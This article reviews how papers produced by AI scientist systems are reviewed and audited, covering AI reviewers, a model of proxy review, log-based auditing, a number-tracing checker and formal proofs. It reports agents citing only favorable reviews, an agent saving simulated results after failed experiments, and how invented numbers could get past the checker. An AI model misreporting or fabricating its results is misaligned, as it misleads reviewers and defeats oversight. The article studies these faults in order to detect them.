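The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also co-authored the study and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. A later run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that they came from one model or its software. Sending the same two papers to ordinary conference reviewers, without saying who wrote them, would help show how much the experts' knowledge mattered.

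### Good criticism, poorly used

The agents in this study also had AI reviewers. One read only the finished paper and followed a NeurIPS review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance.

The AI reviewer's criticisms were often close to those of the experts. Nguyen objected to drawing a general conclusion from a few failures, and the AI reviewer similarly wrote that testing six hand-designed statistics could not establish that no advantage existed. Africa objected to the hand-picked traits, which the AI reviewer called "the friendliest possible case". But it listed such points beside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, which may help explain why the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

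The agents also used three outside review tools. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two gave much more critical reviews. Both agents cited the favorable verdict in their final reports as important context, which shows how an author who consults several AI reviewers can choose to quote the most favorable review.

Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the harsher reviews, because a reliable judge of research could help train better agents. But both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell from this test whether these reviewers would have recognized a good paper. Beel and colleagues had the same problem with their seven papers until they tried human-written ones.

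### How authors and reviewers might adapt to each other

If proxies for quality are enough to get a paper accepted, researchers have less reason to do anything more. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the possible consequences.

In the model, authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, which aims at what reviewers are likely to reward, and exploratory work, which aims at a contribution that is less certain to be recognized. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on easy-to-judge signals such as presentation, a familiar structure or an automated score. People and software can both use any of these strategies. Authors and reviewers each gradually move toward the choice that currently brings them greater rewards.

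Liu and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. An acceptance adds 1 to an author's payoff, acceptance-oriented work subtracts 0.1, and exploratory work subtracts 0.2.

| Kind of research | Chance of acceptance, careful review | Author's net gain | Chance of acceptance, proxy review | Author's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 45% | 0.35 | 65% | 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 65% | 0.45 | 45% | 0.25 |

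If y is the share of reviews that use proxies, an author's extra gain from acceptance-oriented work is

−0.1 + 0.4y

This becomes positive when y passes 25%, so authors begin to switch while most reviews are still careful. Reviewers respond to their workload. The model assumes that acceptance-oriented authors increase it, either by submitting more papers or by submitting papers that take longer to check. If x is the share of such authors, a reviewer's extra gain from using proxies is

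−0.2 + 0.4x

This becomes positive when x passes 50%. Above both thresholds, each group gives the other more reason to continue. Below both, exploratory research and careful review support each other in the same way. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, and which one a community reaches depends on where it starts and how fast each group adapts.

The venue accepts 65% of submissions in both outcomes, so one could not tell from publication counts which outcome it was in. But suppose an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has a value of 0.6. The average value per submission is then 0.65 with careful review and 0.39 with proxy review, which is 40% lower.

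A community in the worse outcome has trouble leaving it. An author who switches to exploratory work gets fewer papers accepted while reviewers still use proxies, and a reviewer who starts checking carefully takes on more work without changing what authors submit. With these numbers, the community would recover if an institution paid for careful review of more than 75% of papers, or rewarded reviewers by more than 0.2 for it. A temporary reward can also work if it lasts until enough people have switched.

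The problem gets worse when papers take less effort to produce. If acceptance-oriented authors submit two papers for every one from an exploratory author, they gain 0.70 compared with 0.45, even when every review is careful. Careful review alone then can't keep authors from switching to this approach. This result is the most relevant to AI scientist systems, which can produce papers much faster than people can review them. ICLR 2026 already needed 76,139 reviews for 19,525 submissions.

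### Limits of the model

Liu and colleagues don't claim to forecast what will happen at any particular conference. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether a real conference has two stable outcomes. A study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, which Liu and colleagues cite, provides some indirect evidence for the assumption that proxies work against exploratory research. People were more likely to select the proposals that human raters considered novel, but GPT-4o was not. However, this evidence concerns grant proposals rather than finished papers, and only one language model.

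The 40% loss is also an assumption. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 instead of 0.6, the proxy outcome would be better, at 0.78 per submission, and everyone in the model would still behave the same way. Whether the cycle harms science depends on what the accepted papers are worth, which we can't determine from reviewers' scores.

The cycle also requires authors and reviewers to reinforce each other's behavior. If a conference recruited enough reviewers, or if better tools made checking easy, an increase in papers written to get accepted would not necessarily push reviewers toward proxies. When Liu and colleagues removed this effect, both communities they tested returned to careful review.

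The basic model has no separate penalty for an author when someone later finds that a published result is false. If work aimed at acceptance were wrong more often, such a penalty would make it less attractive, but how much less would depend on how often anyone checks papers after publication.

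## Checks that compare the paper with the work

Anyone checking a paper after publication needs its run records, which an AI scientist system can save in full. But released systems seldom provide the random seeds, traces and intermediate outputs needed to check a result, according to a survey by Ding and colleagues that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite.

### Auditing with and without the run records

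In a study published in *PNAS* in October 2026, Luo and colleagues measured how much such records would help. Their auditor, a language model, had to decide whether a research project contained a particular fault. It looked for the four faults from their tests of AI scientist systems and a fifth, replacing or altering the data without saying so. For each fault, half the projects contained it and half were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

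Some of the faulty examples came from the systems' ordinary output. Neither system had trained on test data or clearly misused its measures, so the researchers created examples of these faults by changing code, intermediate results or logs in otherwise normal projects.

In one condition, the auditor received the task description, the finished paper and rules for detecting the fault. In the other, it also received the complete logs and code.

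| What the auditor received | Correct verdicts | F1 | Faulty projects flagged | Clean projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 53.7% | 0.42 | about 34% | about 26% |
| Paper, logs and code | 81.5% | 0.81 | about 79% | about 16% |

Luo and colleagues give the accuracy and F1 scores in the text. The last two columns are estimates from those scores, and they assume that the overall figures pool all the cases. If t is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags and f is the share of clean ones, then with equal numbers of each

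accuracy = (1 + t − f) / 2

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f)

The auditor missed about two-thirds of the faulty projects when it had only the paper. With the records, it could detect selective reporting by comparing a reported result with all the other results the system had obtained. The code showed what data each program had used.

Outside the experiment, faulty and clean papers will rarely come in equal numbers. Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain a certain fault. At the estimated rates, an auditor with the records would flag about 16 of those 20, along with 13 of the 80 clean papers, so a little over half of the flagged papers would be faulty. An auditor with only the papers would flag about 7 faulty and 21 clean ones, so only a quarter of the flagged papers would be faulty, compared with a fifth if it picked papers at random.

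False alarms can be more common than this. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test by Chelate and Heuer in which language models reviewed statistical programs, some with planted flaws. The models almost always detected the flaws, but they also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct programs. An auditor that flags everything would have a perfect detection rate, so developers should report the false alarm rate as well.

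Luo and colleagues caution that their auditor is not general-purpose. It worked from written rules for each fault, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed over a long project. It also depends on the logs, so it could miss anything they don't include.

*RECLAIM* (2026) provides some evidence about runs without planted faults. In this test, AI agents try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and Claude Sonnet 5 audits each attempt. The auditor reads the agent's files and transcript, and is instructed to treat the final report as unverified claims. Three people divided all 396 runs among themselves and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on whether the agent had reproduced the claim matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82.

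If the auditor was equally likely to be too lenient or too strict, a person would have rejected about 18 of every 100 runs that the auditor rated successful, and the auditor would have rejected about 18 of every 100 that a person accepted. This level of agreement is useful for finding suspicious runs, but seems too low to justify accusing anyone of misconduct.

The *RECLAIM* auditor can recalculate a figure from the saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment. It can therefore show whether the paper describes what the agent did, but not whether another team would get the same result. The program may also be wrong even if the records show accurately what it did. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites an earlier finding that simulation code can run without errors and still solve the wrong equations. It cites another that agents assigned to clean up data found errors within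 a single row of a table but missed errors spanning several rows.

### Tracing one number

Some checks on numbers need only the paper. The GRIM test, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention alongside statcheck, detects averages that are impossible with the stated number of participants. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average can't be 3.45, because a total of 96 gives 3.43 and a total of 97 gives 3.46. The test can't detect a possible average that came from the wrong experiment.

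Searching the run records for a reported number is a nearly useless check. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, a simple search accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that human annotators had judged unsupported, most of which were misattributed.

The researchers therefore built a checker that tries to establish whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no language model and works in five steps:

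1. **Collect the claims.** The checker extracts every number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It also saves the surrounding 160 characters or, for a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It skips whole numbers, since most are counts or years, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues evaluate only claims with at least two significant digits.
2. **Collect the candidate sources.** It goes through the result files and logs and saves each number with its label, such as a column heading or the rest of the log line. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number in the agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
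3. **Match the values.** A source matches if it rounds to the reported number. For percentages, 0.0804 also matches 8.04%. The checker sets aside matches from large blocks of raw data, which are unlikely to be the source of a summary result.
4. **Score the context.** It counts the words that the claim's context shares with the source's label and file path.
5. **Try decoys.** It repeats the scoring with slightly different, wrong values to see whether they do just as well.

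The score in the fourth step is

score = words shared / √(words in either × words in the claim's context)

Suppose the claim's context has nine different content words, the source has six, and they share three. There are 12 different words altogether, so the score is 3/√(12 × 9), or about 0.29. If they share only one word, there are 14 different words and the score is 1/√(14 × 9), or about 0.09. The minimum for certification is 0.12.

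Including all the words in the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels, which would otherwise overlap with almost any sentence. Matching exact words works better here than comparing meanings. The checker certified 57 of 129 claims when it counted shared words, but only 21 when the researchers had it measure similarity in meaning instead. Labels in result files are often abbreviations, and a single term such as "std" can be the only sign that a number is a standard deviation rather than an average.

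For a reported value of 0.4583, the decoys are ten nearby numbers from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the claim only if the real value scores higher than every decoy. If the ranking were random, that would happen one time in eleven. The decoys help in files with hundreds of similar results, where almost any value has a plausible label next to it.

Two examples from the labeled papers show how the checker works. In one paper, the agent reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two sources matched this value. The better match was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", and its score of 0.38 was higher than any decoy's, so the checker certified the claim. In another paper, a method's result of 0.1000 matched 24 sources. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The annotators agreed with both verdicts.

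The context score and the decoys protect against different errors. The context score alone raised the share of accepted claims that were traceable from 77% to 92%, and adding the decoys did not raise it further. However, the researchers also tested values that they had deliberately changed to be wrong. The checker would have certified 18.9% of these with the context score alone, but only 1.3% with the decoys added. Decoys are therefore most useful against invented numbers, which were rare in the labeled sample.

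### What happens to 100 claims

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the checker's rules before they labeled any results. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labeled results, and annotators judged 78 of those 85 to be traceable (92%, with a plausible range of 84% to 97%). The sample deliberately included many certified results, and correcting for this lowers the share of a paper's results that the checker certifies to about 23%.

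For a paper with 100 such results, this gives roughly the following:

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 21 | 44 to 55 |
| Not traceable | 2 | 22 to 33 |

The ranges in the last column come from the researchers' two samples, in which 57% and 72% of the uncertified claims were traceable. Rejecting every uncertified number would mean rejecting 44 to 55 good ones along with 22 to 33 bad ones. A missing certificate is therefore poor evidence against a number, although certification is good evidence for it.

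The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. In 13 cases, the checker found the right source and the value beat every decoy, but the context score was slightly too low, typically because one sentence contained several numbers. In six, the decoys did as well as the real value. In the other 18, a different source scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a vague label. Clearer labels and fewer numbers per sentence would probably help the checker certify many of these. It would be simplest for the agent to give the file and line for each number, although someone would still have to check each reference.

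A language model can recover many of the claims the checker missed, but it also accepts too many unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same context and three best-matching sources that the annotators had seen. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, about twice as many as the checker certified in the same sample. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted 7.

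The two methods work better together. Both accepted 52 of the 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable. When the language model accepted a claim that the checker had not certified, it was right 80% of the time. The researchers recommend letting the checker certify what it can and using the language model to sort the remaining claims for people to review.

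### What a traced number does not prove

A certified number can still come from a bad experiment, since tracing does not detect test-set leakage or selective reporting. The audits by Luo and colleagues are better suited to finding these faults because they examine what the system did as well as where a number came from.

Because the checker leaves out whole numbers, it would miss some of the clearest false statements in the October 2026 test, such as those about how many rounds of training or repeated runs an agent had done. It would also skip sentences without numbers, such as a statement that two methods followed an identical training schedule. A person or a language model has to compare each of these statements with the code and logs.

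The checker also relies on the result files being genuine. It identifies them largely by format, so an agent could get an invented number certified by writing it into a results file with a clear label. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not report any agent doing this deliberately, but Chen and colleagues' coding agent had saved simulated results after its experiments failed. The software that runs the experiments could protect against this by writing the files itself and preventing the agent from editing them. Someone would still have to read the code to find out whether it measured anything real.

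### What a formal proof guarantees

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A tired human referee might overlook a missing step in a confidently written proof, but the prose has no effect on the kernel's check. If the proof is complete and the kernel accepts it, a mistake in the reasoning is very unlikely, since it would require a fault in the kernel.

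A proof written in Lean still needs some simple checks. An author can mark a gap in the proof with the word "sorry", and Lean will process the file with only a warning. An author can also add an axiom, and a false axiom can make it possible to prove anything. A reader can easily find both problems by having Lean list the axioms behind a theorem.

Checking that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem in the paper is harder. Suppose the theorem is that every number of a certain kind is even, but a mistake in the formal definition means that no number satisfies it. The formal theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Ordinary notation can also be misleading. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula with a subtraction may not mean what a mathematician expects.

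In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, only some of which came with Lean proofs. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on the definitions and the theorem statement, which are usually much shorter than the argument. Otherwise, someone has to check the argument itself. Either way, a person still has to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters.

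Formal proof has limited use for the papers that most AI scientist systems write. Lean could confirm a theorem about a training method, but not that the method improved accuracy by 2.1 points on a set of images. The second claim is about what happened when a program ran, so checking it requires the run records or a new run.

### Testing a hypothesis in the laboratory

In biology and chemistry, the corresponding test is often a laboratory experiment. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, built Robin, an AI system that searches the literature for possible treatments. Undark reports that Robin identified a potential drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analyzed the data. Luo and colleagues explain that human researchers carry out the laboratory work and Robin uses the results to refine its hypotheses.

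An experiment gives better evidence for a hypothesis than a well-written argument does, because the result doesn't depend on how plausible the hypothesis sounds. People working in the lab can also notice a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument that a program would miss.

But Robin also analyzed the results, so the laboratory work is not an independent check of the whole process. Robin could still pick a favorable measure or leave out a failed comparison, as other systems have done with computer experiments. An outside researcher would need the complete data to rule this out. A promising laboratory result is also far from showing that a drug works in patients. It supports only the hypothesis tested, so other statements in the same report could still be false.

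Undark also reports that researchers at three US national laboratories have built fully automated, AI-driven materials laboratories. These could speed up physical tests, but instrument records would matter more because fewer people would be watching.

### Cheap papers and expensive checks

Generating a paper is now inexpensive. Jeff Clune estimated that the AI Scientist produced a formally passable machine-learning paper for about $140, and Scientific American reports that this took at most 15 hours. A graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

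Liu and colleagues argue that generating a paper is becoming easier than finding out whether it contributes reliable knowledge. That is plausible, but they don't measure the effort either task takes, and some kinds of checks take much more effort than others.

A language model can read a run's logs and saved outputs in minutes, according to *RECLAIM*. Rerunning the number checker costs almost nothing, but large projects can still be a problem. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to check all 135 papers from the October 2026 test, 31 of them (23%) could not be checked because of their size. Fifteen had result files so large that the check exceeded a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes, and the other 16 exceeded the 10 gigabytes of available storage.

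Auditing with the strongest models costs more. To save computing costs, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had their second judge grade most of its 30 papers only once. It did 38 gradings in total, compared with the 120 needed to grade every paper four times.

Human review takes the most time. In the example with 100 results, the checker leaves 77 for someone to examine. At an assumed three minutes each, that is nearly four hours, slightly more than the human work Beel and colleagues needed to produce each of their papers. Three minutes allows no time for reading the code or repeating an experiment, and it could easily be too little for a reader who doesn't know how the project's files are organized.

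It takes less work to show that a paper is unreliable than to show that it is sound. If 25 of a paper's 100 numbers are unsupported, a person who checks ten at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only two are unsupported, the chance is about 19%, and one of those two could be the paper's main result. Random checks can therefore catch careless work with little effort, but the numbers behind the main conclusion need checking every time.

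Checking earlier can also save money. With Carl and Zochi, human experts have to verify the output before each system moves from the idea to the experiments, before it prepares the presentation, and at the end. If they find a badly designed test at the first check, nobody has to pay for the experiments or trace the resulting numbers. But each system then needs an expert throughout the project, which reduces the savings expected from automation.

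Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the complete logs and code for generated papers. They acknowledge that storage costs and proprietary software will make this difficult in some cases. Reviewers already have too many papers and could not read all this material, so the proposal depends on AI auditors to find the parts that need attention. Luo and colleagues also suggest that people who submit a generated paper run the audit first, which would shift some of the work to those who chose to produce it.
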